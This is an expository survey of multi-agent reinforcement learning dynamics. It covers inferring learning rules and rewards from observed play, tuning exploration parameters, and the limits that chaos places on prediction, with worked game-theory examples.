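| Uncoupled learning | The other agents' policies matter only through the agent's own rewards | Agents that reason about their partners' payoffs |
| Elimination of dominated actions | Agents eventually abandon an action that is always worse than some alternative | Q-learners that explore |

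For Q-learners, Sakos and colleagues use a version of positive correlation that corrects each reward for exploration. The Q-learner that hunted stag 80 per cent of the time and then moved back towards 50 per cent would violate the ordinary constraint but satisfy the corrected one.

Each constraint has to hold for every possible joint policy, not just the observed ones, and checking this directly is computationally intractable. Sum-of-squares optimisation replaces the check with a search for a certificate. A square is never negative, and neither is a square multiplied by a probability, so an expression made up only of such terms cannot be negative either. Take matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, where the replicator equation for agent A is $\dot x=2x(1-x)(2y-1)$. Positive correlation requires $\dot x(2y-1)\ge0$, and the certificate is

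$$2x(1-x)(2y-1)^2=2x\left[(1-x)(2y-1)\right]^2+2(1-x)\left[x(2y-1)\right]^2$$

A computer can use semidefinite programming, a standard method, to search for the polynomial and its certificates at the same time. Allowing higher-degree polynomials gives better approximations but takes more computation.

Sakos and colleagues prove that if the true equations are smooth and satisfy the constraints, some polynomial follows their paths as closely as desired over any finite time, while nearly satisfying the constraints. The theorem does not give the degree required or guarantee that five observations are enough to find the polynomial.

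### How much the constraints decide

Sakos and colleagues first tested SIAR on this version of matching pennies, with agents that followed the replicator dynamics from $x=0.25$ and $y=0.125$. They gave SIAR five exact policies and speeds from between times 0 and 0.8, limited it to polynomials of degree three or less, and required forward invariance and positive correlation. They compared it with SINDy, a general method that fits equations with few terms. SINDy was accurate only near the observations, while SIAR followed the true path until the test ended at time 10. SIAR's predicted directions were also nearly identical to the true ones everywhere.

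A little algebra explains this success. A cubic in $x$ and $y$ has ten coefficients, so five observations alone cannot determine it. But positive correlation requires $p(x,y)$ to have the same sign as $2y-1$, so $p$ must contain that factor. When $x=0$, the probability cannot fall, so $p$ cannot be negative. For $y$ below one half, positive correlation says that $p$ cannot be positive either, so $p$ must be zero at $x=0$. The same argument applies at $x=1$. The polynomial therefore also contains the factors $x$ and $1-x$, which already makes it a cubic:

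$$p(x,y)=c\,x(1-x)(2y-1)$$

Only the speed $c$ remains unknown, and one exact observation is enough to find it. At the starting point, $\dot x$ is about −0.281, which gives $c=2$.

The constraints thus left only one kind of cubic, the replicator equation at an unknown speed. If the agents had used infinitesimal gradient ascent, whose speed does not depend on $x$, the same fit would still have returned a replicator equation. The observer could detect the mistake only from the fit's remaining error at the five observations. SIAR's accuracy in this test is good evidence that the constraints are powerful, but weaker evidence that the method can tell learning rules apart.

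Noise makes the constraints more important. In a second version of the test, Sakos and colleagues added random errors to the policies and calculated the speeds from successive observations 0.2 time units apart. An error of 0.01 in each policy can put the calculated speed off by 0.1, more than a third of agent A's true initial speed. SIAR still recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with both constraints, but did worse with fewer.

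SIAR needs action probabilities, but an outside observer sees only the actions. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 plays, during which the policy must stay almost constant. The method suits large populations better, since an observer can, for example, count what share of drivers take each road.

Two further tests were harder. In the first, between two and ten agents each chose one of two routes, and each agent's penalty was the number of agents on its route. With ten agents, there are 252 equilibria in which half take each route, so the observer has to predict which one the group will reach. For each setting, Sakos and colleagues fitted 100 models, each to five observations from a different path lasting 0.25 time units. They tested each model from 1,000 random starting points and counted a prediction as correct if it ended within 0.01 of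 the true end point. The models were always correct for the replicator dynamics and for the log-barrier dynamics, a related rule in which rare actions change more slowly. For Q-learning, the lowest score was 96.1 per cent, for two agents and polynomials of degree four. With polynomials of degree five, that score rose to 100 per cent.

The Q-learning test also shows how SIAR can estimate a learning parameter. The agents' temperature was 0.2, and the researchers searched between 0 and 1 for the value that best fitted the data. They first had to assume the corrected form of positive correlation. The scores measure where the agents end up, so they don't show how accurately the search recovered the temperature.

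The last test used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player gains 0.25 from each tie and the other loses 0.25. The replicator dynamics can then be chaotic. SIAR's predicted paths stayed within 0.01 of the true ones for at least eight Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Over eight of them an error grows about 3,000-fold, so the fitted equation must have been very accurate.

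At best, SIAR recovers the equation for how the agents' behaviour changes on average in one known game. Cross learning and regret minimisation have the same equation in the limit of small steps, so SIAR could not tell them apart even if it recovered that equation exactly. An auditor who wants to know which program the agents are running therefore needs other evidence. This hardly matters to a policymaker who wants to predict the agents' behaviour, and a later method combines SIAR with control to steer it.

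### Forecasts under new payoffs

SIAR's equation has the payoffs of the observed game built into it, so a designer who plans to change the payoffs may not be able to reuse it. In *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a population would respond to a new payoff function, using records of how it responded to earlier ones. Their example is a video platform that wants to know how creators would change the kinds of content they make under a new reward scheme.

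Their method, PA-RmD, assumes that a population trades the gain from changing its behaviour against the cost of changing it. If $x$ lists the share of the population taking each action and $u(x)$ lists the payoffs, the shares change in the direction

$$\dot x=\arg\max_{z}\left\{u(x)^{\top}z-\tfrac12 z^{\top}G(x)z\right\}$$

where the entries of $z$ must add up to zero. The first term is the gain from shifting people towards better-paid actions. The second is the cost, and a neural network learns the matrix $G$ from the observed changes. Because $G$ does not depend on the payoffs, the designer can insert a new $u$ and calculate the new path.

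With only two actions, the formula reduces to $\dot x=c(x)g$, where $g$ is the payoff advantage of the first action. Cross learning corresponds to $c(x)=\alpha x(1-x)$ and infinitesimal gradient ascent to a constant $c$, so learning $c$ from data could distinguish these two rules. But the formula has no exploration term, so it cannot represent a Q-learner that explores. Wang and colleagues prove that in their model, as long as every action remains in use, the population stops changing if and only if all actions have equal payoffs. This property is useful if the real population behaves that way, but the model cannot fit a population that behaves differently, however much data is available.

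PA-RmD assumes the form of the learning rule and estimates the unknown part, so it is partly a method for recovering the rule. Wang and colleagues judge it mainly by its forecasts. They trained it on some payoff functions and tested it on others, in cyclic games similar to rock-paper-scissors and in congestion games. The table gives the average error over whole paths when the population followed the replicator dynamics.

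| Game | PA-RmD | Best other method | SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, 3 actions | 0.021 | 0.141 | 0.305 |
| Cyclic, 4 actions | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.211 |
| Congestion, 3 actions | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.088 |
| Congestion, 4 actions | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.052 |

SIAR's large errors do not contradict its earlier results. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same payoff information, but they acknowledge that SIAR was built to identify dynamics within an observed game.

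The three-action cyclic game shows where PA-RmD's advantage comes from. It has only two payoff functions, ordinary rock-paper-scissors and a version in which every winner becomes a loser. When the data come from only one of them, the population shares determine the payoffs, so a flexible model cannot tell whether the population is responding to the shares or to the payoffs. PA-RmD resolves this by assumption, because its formula reverses the predicted motion when all the payoffs are reversed.

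The method also had the lowest errors for multiplicative weights, a learning rule that moves in discrete steps and does not fit the formula exactly. In general, the method's guarantee requires that the payoffs seen in training can be combined to give the new payoffs at each state, and the bound on the error grows as this becomes harder. For a single step, the bound also scales with the square of the time between observations.

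Wang and colleagues also used records of trending YouTube videos from ten countries over 122 dates, divided into 15 categories. They trained PA-RmD on three to nine of the countries and predicted the rest, and it had the lowest error every time. The records contained no payoffs, so the team constructed them from user engagement. The result supports PA-RmD as a forecasting method, but what it learned can't be checked against a known learning rule, because there isn't one for this data.

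### Rewards from successive policies

Both methods so far require the observer to know the payoffs. If the observer doesn't know them, watching the agents learn can help to reveal them. A finished policy that always takes one action shows only that this action is best, but the speed at which an agent moves towards it can show by how much. A learner also makes mistakes that an expert would avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that show an observer what to avoid.

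Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced this form of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning from a Learner*. They assume that the learner's policy improves over time. Their method is based on soft policy improvement, in which each new policy is a softmax of the old policy's action values. In their experiments, an observer trained on the recovered reward could outperform the agent it had watched.

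Ramponi and colleagues replace steady improvement with the assumption that the learner follows the gradient of its expected reward, since real learners sometimes get worse. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as which region of a grid the agent is in. If $\theta_t$ lists the parameters of the learner's policy at step $t$ and $\omega$ lists the unknown weights, then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,\nabla\psi(\theta_t)\,\omega$$

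Here $\psi$ is the discounted total of each feature the policy collects, and $\nabla\psi$ measures how those totals respond to small changes in the parameters. The observer knows everything except the weights $\omega$, and uses least squares to find the values that best explain the observed changes.

Suppose a learner in a one-state problem has two actions, and its only parameter is the log odds of the first. Its update is then $\alpha x(1-x)g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $x$ is the probability of the first action, and $g$ is how much more that action is worth than the second. If the learner starts at even odds with a step size of 0.1 and the log odds rise by 0.025, $g$ must be $0.025/(0.1\times0.25)=1$. If the observer doesn't know the step size, an advantage of 0.5 with a step size of 0.2 fits just as well. With more features, the observer can still recover the relative sizes of the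 weights, and Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones.

An observer rarely sees policy parameters. Ramponi and colleagues therefore also propose a version called LOGEL, which uses recorded states and actions. It first finds the parameters most likely to have produced each batch, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses only states and actions, but assumes that the learner's step size is small and known to the observer.

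Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL on a grid with five regions, using four learners. Only one used an ordinary policy gradient, and another was a Q-learner. LOGEL recovered the reward weights for all four. The older method of Jacq and colleagues failed for the policy-gradient learner and needed more observations for two of the others. LOGEL also found a useful reward in both simulated robot tasks. Training on its reward was slower in one task, and the older method failed in the other. The comparison somewhat favoured LOGEL, because it was given hand-chosen features for the robots' rewards, while the older method had to learn a neural network.

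LOGEL can recover the reward even from learners that break its assumption, but this helps less with identifying the learning rule. A method that works equally well for a Q-learner and a gradient learner provides little evidence about which one produced the observed behaviour.

These tests involved one learner at a time. Ramponi and colleagues mention multi-agent settings as a motivation, because an agent may need to know what its partners want before they have finished learning. In these settings, a partner's changing policy also changes the learner's gradient. In the stag hunt, the advantage of stag is $3y-2$ when the partner hunts stag with probability $y$. An observer who tracks $y$ can work out both numbers in the formula from the learner's steps at two different values of $y$. If the observer ignored the partner, they would look for one fixed reward and find none that fits.

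### Rewards when the rule is only partly known

Gradient learning is a strong assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from an agent's actions under weaker assumptions. They first assume only that the agent is a no-regret learner. Many learning rules satisfy this condition, so an observer may be able to rely on it without knowing which rule the agent uses.

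The observer can then easily find the best action by guessing that it is whichever action the learner took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by following these guesses exceeds the learner's regret bound by at most 1, so the average loss approaches zero over time.

The rest of the reward cannot be recovered in general. Suppose a learner happens to take the best action in every round. It has no regret, and its record is the same whether the second-best action gives almost as much reward or none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference there is some no-regret learner for which the average error in the estimated reward never disappears.

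Their other model makes the stronger assumptions that the agent chooses actions by a softmax of its estimated rewards and that these estimates approach the true values quickly enough. The observer can then treat each action's share of the whole record as its probability under a softmax policy and calculate the rewards from these shares, because early mistakes matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of the full reward estimate for this method. The method also extends to environments with several states, where it recovers the values of actions. The observer must know the softmax temperature, and must also know the sum of the rewards because a softmax policy reveals only the differences between them.

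Both models assume one learner in an environment with fixed rules, so they do not cover two agents that are learning together.

### Rewards in games

When the partner's policy does not change, the learner faces a stable problem, but the observer learns about the reward only under that policy. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) characterises the set of rewards compatible with observed behaviour in games, according to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. For a softmax player, behaviour against a fixed partner determines the average reward of each action only up to a constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* examines whether an observer can still make good decisions using such a reward.

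The paper considers a leader who commits to a policy $\mu$ and a follower who responds to it. The follower takes action $b$ with probability

$$\nu_\mu(b)\propto\exp\left(\eta\sum_a\mu(a)\,r_2(a,b)\right)$$

where $r_2$ is the follower's reward and $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\tau$. Only the average over the leader's actions appears in the formula, so different rewards with the same average produce the same behaviour.

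In the stag hunt, suppose the leader always hunts stag with probability 0.9 and $\eta$ is 1. Stag is then worth 0.7 more than hare to the follower, who hunts stag 67 per cent of the time. A follower who prefers stag by 0.7 whatever the leader does would behave identically, so no number of observations at 0.9 can distinguish the two. If the leader switched to hare, the first follower would hunt stag only 12 per cent of the time, while the second would still do so 67 per cent of the time. If the leader also tries hunting stag with probability 0.1, the first follower's advantage for stag becomes −1.7, and the two observations together identify how that advantage depends on the leader's probability.

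*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* proves that in some games this ambiguity lowers what the leader earns, whichever fixed policy it chooses. Even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee with a probability above one half that the loss falls below a certain positive amount. The loss is the difference between what the leader earns using the inferred reward and what it could earn if it knew the true one.

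The leader therefore has to vary its policy. After a warm-up phase, the paper's algorithm estimates the follower's reward, chooses the policy to which the follower's response should be most informative, and updates the estimate. The upper bound on the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions halve it. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

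The leader needs to know a lot in advance, including its own reward, the features that make up the follower's reward, and $\eta$. The proof also requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with $\eta$ and the size of the rewards, although the algorithm can run with a shorter one. A nearly optimal follower rarely takes its worse actions, so its play contains little information about them.

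In a simulation based on wildlife protection, a ranger patrol had to infer what poachers wanted from how they responded to its routes. Over 50 runs, choosing the patrols actively did about as well as or better than every other method, including those given examples of play from a known equilibrium.

The proof covers only games with one state, and the paper leaves games with several states open. The proof also requires a follower that responds fully to each new policy. A follower that is still learning would respond partly to the leader's earlier policies, and the leader could mistake that delay for a difference in the follower's objective.

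## Can a designer choose learning parameters that give the intended behaviour?

A designer knows the payoffs and the learning rule, which an outside observer has to infer, but still has to find settings that lead to the intended behaviour. Designers usually train the agents many times with different settings and keep the settings that work best. Bloembergen and colleagues call this cumbersome and recommend analysing the learning dynamics instead.

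The designer first writes the equations for the game, leaving the parameter as a symbol, and finds the fixed points for each possible value. The designer then checks which fixed points are stable and how large their basins of attraction are, and picks a value at which the intended behaviour is stable and easy to reach. Finally, the designer checks this choice by running the real learning algorithm with it, because the equations leave out chance and assume small steps.

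Solving equations can replace many training runs. Testing 20 temperatures from 25 starting points, with ten seeds each, takes 5,000 runs. With two agents and two actions, the designer can instead solve a pair of equations 20 times. The equations also show how close a setting is to the value at which the behaviour disappears. Training runs can miss this, because a setting just below that value may still succeed in every run. However, repeated training works in any environment a computer can simulate, and parameter sweeps are still normal in deep learning.

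### Choosing a temperature

In the battle of the sexes, two agents want to choose the same option but disagree about which. If both choose the first option, agent A earns 2 and agent B earns 1. If both choose the second, A earns 1 and B earns 2. Otherwise they earn nothing. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that A and B choose the first option. It is then worth $3y-1$ more than the second to A, and $3x-2$ more to B. Softmax Q-learners stop changing when

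$$\tau\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=3y-1,\qquad \tau\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=3x-2$$

The two agents' positions mirror each other, so there is always a solution with $y=1-x$, where each agent favours its own option equally strongly. On that line both equations reduce to

$$2-3x=\tau\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

To see whether this solution is stable, suppose chance raises A's log odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, by a small amount $\delta$. This raises $x$ by $x(1-x)\delta$, which makes the first option more attractive to B and moves B's log odds by $3x(1-x)\delta/\tau$. B's change then acts on A in the same way. If $3x(1-x)/\tau$ is below 1, each response is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows. The stable point therefore splits when

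$$\tau=3x(1-x)$$

Solving this together with the previous equation gives $x\approx0.584$ and $\tau\approx0.729$. There is one stable joint policy above the critical temperature and two below it, one near each way of coordinating, with an unstable point between them. Bloembergen and colleagues report that Kaisers and Tuyls found this bifurcation in 2011.

The table gives solutions of the equations at four temperatures. The three temperatures below the critical value each have two mirror-image outcomes, and the table shows the one in which the agents settle on A's favourite.

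| Temperature | A chooses first option | B chooses first option | They coordinate | A's average reward | B's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% | 49% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 74% | 58% | 54% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 85% | 82% | 1.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 96% | 96% | 1.93 | 0.96 |

At a temperature of 1, each agent leans towards its own favourite, so both earn slightly less than the 0.75 they would each get by tossing coins. Lowering the temperature to just below the critical value hardly helps them coordinate, and it leaves B worse off than before. A designer who wants reliable coordination has to choose a much lower temperature.

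The temperature can also be too low. At 0.1, once the agents have settled on A's favourite, A tries the other option about twice in a billion plays. If the payoffs later changed, A would be unlikely to find out.

A shared temperature determines how reliably the agents coordinate, but not which option they choose. Below the critical value, they settle on A's favourite if $x+y$ starts above 1 and on B's if it starts below 1. If both agents begin at even odds, $x+y$ starts at exactly 1 and the outcome depends on chance. The designer can influence the outcome by giving the agents unequal initial estimates.

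The battle of the sexes is unusual because it changes gradually at its critical temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan found that in most coordination games, one of the stable outcomes disappears abruptly as exploration increases. The outcome that remains is near the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner who chooses each action half the time. In the stag hunt, hunting hare earns an average of 3 against this partner and hunting stag earns 2.5, so both players hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

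The same equations give a critical temperature of about 0.321 for the stag hunt. At 0.30, a pair that nearly always hunts stag at the start settles at hunting it 94 per cent of the time. At 0.33, the same pair ends up hunting stag about 0.2 per cent of the time. A designer who had tested only 0.30 would have no reason to expect this from such a small change in temperature.

Giving the agents different temperatures can create outcomes that a designer would not expect from the Nash equilibria. Kianercy and Galstyan analyse games with a single equilibrium in which one agent has an action that is always best and the other wants to coordinate. There is one fixed point when the first agent's temperature is very low, there can be three at intermediate temperatures, and there is one again at high temperatures. A designer who checked only the two extremes would miss the range in which the outcome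 depends on the starting point. These games cannot have multiple fixed points if both agents have the same temperature.

### Learning from the best of several rewards

Lowering the temperature keeps agents hunting stag if they already do so, but a pair that starts out equally likely to choose stag or hare still drifts towards hare. A lenient agent, which learns only from the highest of $k$ rewards for an action, can avoid this drift because it ignores many of its partner's early mistakes.

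If the partner hunts stag with probability $y$, all $k$ attempts at stag fail with probability $(1-y)^k$. The best reward is then 1, and otherwise it is 4. Its average is

$$u_{\text{stag}}=4-3(1-y)^k$$

Hare always pays 3. Without exploration, a lenient agent therefore moves towards stag when

$$y>1-3^{-1/k}$$

| Rewards collected, $k$ | Partner's stag probability above which stag looks better |
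|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 0.197 |
| 25 | 0.043 |

A pair that starts at even odds needs only $k=2$ to end up hunting stag. Bloembergen and colleagues plot the dynamics for these four values of $k$, with some exploration, and the basin of attraction of mutual stag hunting grows with each increase in $k$.

Leniency also changes which temperatures work. At a temperature of 1, two ordinary Q-learners end up hunting stag about 20 per cent of the time, while the equation for lenient learners with $k=5$ predicts 73 per cent from any starting point. A designer who tuned the temperature before the leniency could easily reject a combination that works well.

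However, a lenient agent overestimates risky actions. Suppose its partner hunts stag one time in ten and never changes. With $k=25$, the lenient agent values stag at about 3.8, although stag earns it 1.3 on average. It will keep hunting stag and earn 1.7 less per play than it would from hunting hare. Bloembergen and colleagues warn that a very lenient agent can be exploited in this way and can lag behind a changing environment. An agent with $k=25$ needs 25 rewards from an action for each update.

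An agent that looks only at its best rewards also cannot tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. If an action gives a reward of 10 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise, its true value is 0.1, but an agent with $k=25$ will value it at about 2.2.

Leniency does not help when the agents' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner that cooperates half the time, the better of two rewards averages 2.25 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so the agents still learn to defect.

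### Dividing up tasks

Researchers had begun choosing parameters in this way some years earlier. ’t Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied dispersion games, in which $n$ agents choose among $n$ tasks and the team does best when each task has exactly one agent. With ten agents, there are ten billion joint actions, and only about one in 2,750 covers every task.

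The researchers used the equations to choose a temperature for the two-agent game. Agents that choose different tasks earn 1 each. If they choose the same task, a random draw gives 1 to one of them and nothing to the other. The researchers plotted the learning dynamics for each possible result of the draw. Their softmax formula multiplies estimates by the temperature, so their settings of 2 and 10 correspond to temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1 in the usual form. At 0.5, even when the draw favoured a division of labour, each agent would choose its own task only about 83 per cent of the time. The researchers judged this too unreliable and chose 0.1.

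Averaging over the draw gives a stronger reason for the same choice. The first task is worth $\tfrac12-y$ more to A than the second if B chooses the first with probability $y$. The stability argument used for the battle of the sexes then shows that the agents can divide the tasks only if the temperature is below 0.25. At 0.5 they would keep choosing at random, while at 0.1 each would choose its own task about 99 per cent of the time.

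’t Hoen and Tuyls then ran Q-learners from 25 starting points at a temperature of 0.1, and the agents always ended up on different tasks. These runs support the recommended setting, but they do not test the prediction that a temperature of 0.5 would fail.

The method worked less well for large teams. With 100 or more agents, ordinary Q-learners reached only about 80 per cent of the best performance, because they settled on some tasks too early. Choosing tasks at random would cover about 63 per cent of them. Learning in general also becomes less likely to converge as the number of agents grows, according to earlier work cited by Hussain, Leonte and colleagues in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. Larger groups may need more exploration to settle at all.

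’t Hoen and Tuyls therefore changed the rewards as well, using the COllective INtelligence (COIN) framework. David Wolpert and his co-workers developed COIN to design individual rewards that guide learning agents towards what is best for the team. One such reward is the wonderful life utility:

$$\text{WLU}_i=G(a)-G(a_{-i})$$

Here $G(a)$ is the team's reward for the joint action $a$, and $G(a_{-i})$ is the reward the team would get without agent $i$'s choice, so each agent is rewarded for its own contribution. In the version that ’t Hoen and Tuyls used for dispersion games, an agent gets a reward of 1 if it is the only one to choose a task and −1 if another agent chooses the same task.

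For two agents, this makes the difference between the tasks four times as large, which has the same effect on learning as dividing the temperature by four. The critical temperature rises from 0.25 to 1, so the designer has a much wider range of settings to choose from. In larger teams, COIN can also turn a reward into a penalty. When five agents choose the same task, the random draw still gives each of them 0.2 on average, but under COIN each loses 1 and has a strong reason to leave.

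Across 30 runs, teams with the COIN reward solved the assignment problem efficiently as they grew, while ordinary learners failed. The equations help to explain this result, but the published plots are for two agents, so they are weaker evidence about the right parameters for a team of 100.

*An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games* applied the approach to an extension of COIN and reported that the equations predicted the extension's better results. It also reported permanent cycles, which Kianercy and Galstyan attribute to slow convergence. A designer who relies on plots can also mistake slow convergence for a permanent cycle, so it is worth checking the stability of a fixed point algebraically as well.

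### Starting from the intended dynamics

Sometimes no setting of an existing algorithm gives the intended behaviour. For example, Cross learners circle the equilibrium in matching pennies whatever their step size, because their equation has no term that moves them towards it. The designer can then add such a term and look for a learning rule whose average change matches the new equation.

For Cross learning in a game with one state, this is straightforward. Its average update already gives the replicator dynamics. If the agent also adds

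$$-\alpha\tau x_i\left[\ln x_i-\sum_k x_k\ln x_k\right]$$

to the probability of every action $i$ after each play, its average change includes the exploration term from softmax Q-learning. The agent then spirals into the equilibrium, although it still keeps no estimates of value.

Hennes and colleagues used this idea in 2010 to design RESQ-learning for games with several states. Bloembergen and colleagues describe how they began with the equation for networks of learning automata, which have no exploration term, and added one:

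$$\dot x^i_j(s)=\chi_s x^i_j(s)\left[f^i(s,j)-f^i(s,x^i(s))-\tau\Big(\ln x^i_j(s)-\sum_k x^i_k(s)\ln x^i_k(s)\Big)\right]$$

The plus sign before the last sum in the survey must be a misprint, because with it the probabilities would not add up to 1. Hennes and colleagues added a corresponding term to the automata's updates. In a two-state version of matching pennies, RESQ-learning converged, while the original dynamics circled the equilibrium.

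An algorithm's average change can match an equation without the algorithm following that equation in the long run. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, address this gap. They start from the replicator–mutator dynamics, which add a constant pull towards a fixed policy $c$:

$$\dot x_i=x_i\left[f_i-\sum_kx_kf_k\right]+M(c_i-x_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the average reward of action $i$, and $M$ sets the strength of the pull. They derive a small modification of Cross learning and prove that it approximates this equation even though each agent sees only sampled rewards. They also prove that it converges in a class of games that includes zero-sum games. With a finite step size, convergence means that the agents repeatedly return arbitrarily close to the fixed point, rather than stopping there.

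The designer still has to choose $M$. In matching pennies, if $c$ gives both actions equal probability, a larger $M$ makes agents near the equilibrium spiral into it faster, just as a higher temperature does for Q-learners. After one circuit, the agents keep about 28 per cent of their distance from the equilibrium when $M$ is 0.1, compared with 88 per cent when it is 0.01. But a larger $M$ also leaves agents in the prisoner's dilemma further from equilibrium. They cooperate about 4.6 per cent of the time when $M$ is 0.1, compared with 0.5 per cent when it is 0.01.

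Bauer and colleagues found in experiments that frequency-adjusted Q-learning and a practical version of "Win or learn fast" performed worse in larger games, while their own algorithm converged. They also point out that nobody had rigorously proved the link between frequency-adjusted Q-learning and its equation. The final simulation check is therefore even more important when a designer uses that equation to choose a temperature for a larger game.

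In *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, Zhang and Stella avoid such parameters by proposing dynamics for zero-sum games that converge without an added term. They note that terms added to ensure convergence bring extra parameters, which are hard to tune when the payoffs are known and considerably harder when they are not.

### Temporary changes with lasting effects

A designer can also move agents to a different equilibrium by changing a parameter temporarily. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) use this in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* to improve the agents' total reward. The designer raises the temperature until the agents' current equilibrium disappears, lets them move to the remaining one, and lowers the temperature again. The agents stay at the new equilibrium if it remains stable.

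In the example, A earns 10 and B earns 2 if both choose the first option. If both choose the second, A earns 5 and B earns 4. They earn nothing if their choices differ. B's temperature stays at 2, while A's rises from 1 to 5 and then returns to 1. The rewards in the table follow from the fixed points at each stage.

| Stage | A's temperature | A chooses first option | B chooses first option | A's average reward | B's average reward |
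|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 5% | 14% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| During | 5 | 57% | 43% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| After | 1 | 99.7% | 73% | 7.3 | 1.5 |

Both temperatures return to their starting values, but the agents now behave very differently. Their total reward rises from 7.5 to 8.7. But B loses more than half its reward, so this is an improvement only for a designer who cares about the total.

The same method can settle which option the agents choose in the battle of the sexes. Suppose the designer makes A explore so much that it chooses almost at random. The second option is then worth 0.5 more to B than the first. If B's temperature is 1, B still chooses the first option 38 per cent of the time. A is indifferent when B chooses the first option one third of the time, so A moves towards the first option as its own temperature falls. If B's temperature is 0.5, B chooses the first option only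 27 per cent of the time, and A moves towards the second. The outcome switches when B's temperature is $0.5/\ln2\approx0.72$. Once A has settled on an option, the designer lowers B's temperature too.

Yang and colleagues prove that this works in two-action coordination games where exactly one of the two coordinated outcomes gives the highest total reward. The exception is games where both agents lose more by deviating alone from the worse outcome than from the better one, as in the stag hunt. There, an agent loses 2 by leaving mutual hare hunting but only 1 by leaving mutual stag hunting. Raising the temperature therefore moves agents from stag to hare, and lowering it again does not bring them back.

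They also describe a method that can do better than any Nash equilibrium, though it requires one agent to keep exploring. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B chooses first | B chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses first | 0.1, 1.1 | 1, 1 |
| A chooses second | 0, 0 | 1.05, 0.05 |

The best equilibrium is for both to choose the first option, which earns them 1.2 in total. They would earn 2 in total if B chose the second option instead, but B would then gain 0.1 by switching back. If B explores so much that it chooses almost at random, while A explores very little, A still prefers the first option and their total rises to about 1.55. A's exploration temperature has to be very low because its first option is worth only about 0.034 more than its second.

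The total is 1.55 when B's temperature is 0.4, which makes B choose the first option 56 per cent of the time. A then earns about 0.49 instead of 0.1, and B earns about 1.06 instead of 1.1. As B's temperature rises further, the total approaches 1.6 and A's preference for its first option shrinks towards 0.025.

A designer who cannot set the agents' temperatures directly may be able to change their effective temperatures with a flat tax on their rewards. An 80 per cent tax has the same effect on an agent's choices as multiplying its temperature by five. In the earlier example, the designer could tax A at 80 per cent for a while and then remove the tax. Such a tax is one example of steering agents by changing their rewards during learning.

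Temporary exploration can greatly raise or lower the rewards agents eventually receive. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its action. They prove that softmax Q-learning dynamics converge in these games for any number of agents, even if their temperatures differ. They also show that, for any factor, however large, a period of exploration multiplies every agent's eventual reward by at least that factor in some potential games and divides it by at least that factor in others. This holds for whole regions of starting points, and the difference remains after exploration stops.

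Agents that reach the same final temperature through different schedules can end up at different equilibria. A designer who lowers the temperature during training therefore has to analyse the whole schedule, not just the final temperature, to predict the outcome.

In the stag hunt, a designer can move a pair of agents from hunting hare to hunting stag by temporarily changing both their leniency and their temperature. Changing the temperature alone cannot do this. Suppose the pair is stuck hunting hare at a temperature of 0.3. The designer makes both agents lenient, with $k=5$, and raises the temperature to 1. The equations then have only one fixed point, at 73 per cent stag. When the designer returns the temperature to 0.3, the still-lenient pair moves to about 97 per cent stag. Switching leniency off then restores the original settings, and the pair settles at 94 per cent stag.

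## When do the predictions fail?

A prediction about learning agents can concern a single run, the spread of outcomes over many runs, or the long-run behaviour, which is whether the agents settle, cycle or keep changing irregularly. Some of these predictions may be possible when others are not. For example, two Cross learners that both start by hunting stag two-thirds of the time may end up hunting either animal. Nobody can tell in advance which, but a designer can run many pairs to estimate how often they end up hunting stag, and can expect nearly every pair to settle on one animal. Chaos, large groups, random noise and neural networks each undermine different kinds of prediction.

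### Chaos

In the stag hunt, a small error in the starting policies matters only near the boundary between the two outcomes. In a chaotic system, small errors grow from almost every starting point. If two paths start a tiny distance $d(0)$ apart, then for as long as they remain close,

$$d(t)\approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

$\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, and $1/\lambda$ is the Lyapunov time. If a designer knows the starting policies to within 0.001 and needs a forecast accurate to within 0.1, the forecast is accurate enough until the error has grown a hundredfold, which takes about 4.6 Lyapunov times. Measuring the policies a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 6.9 Lyapunov times.

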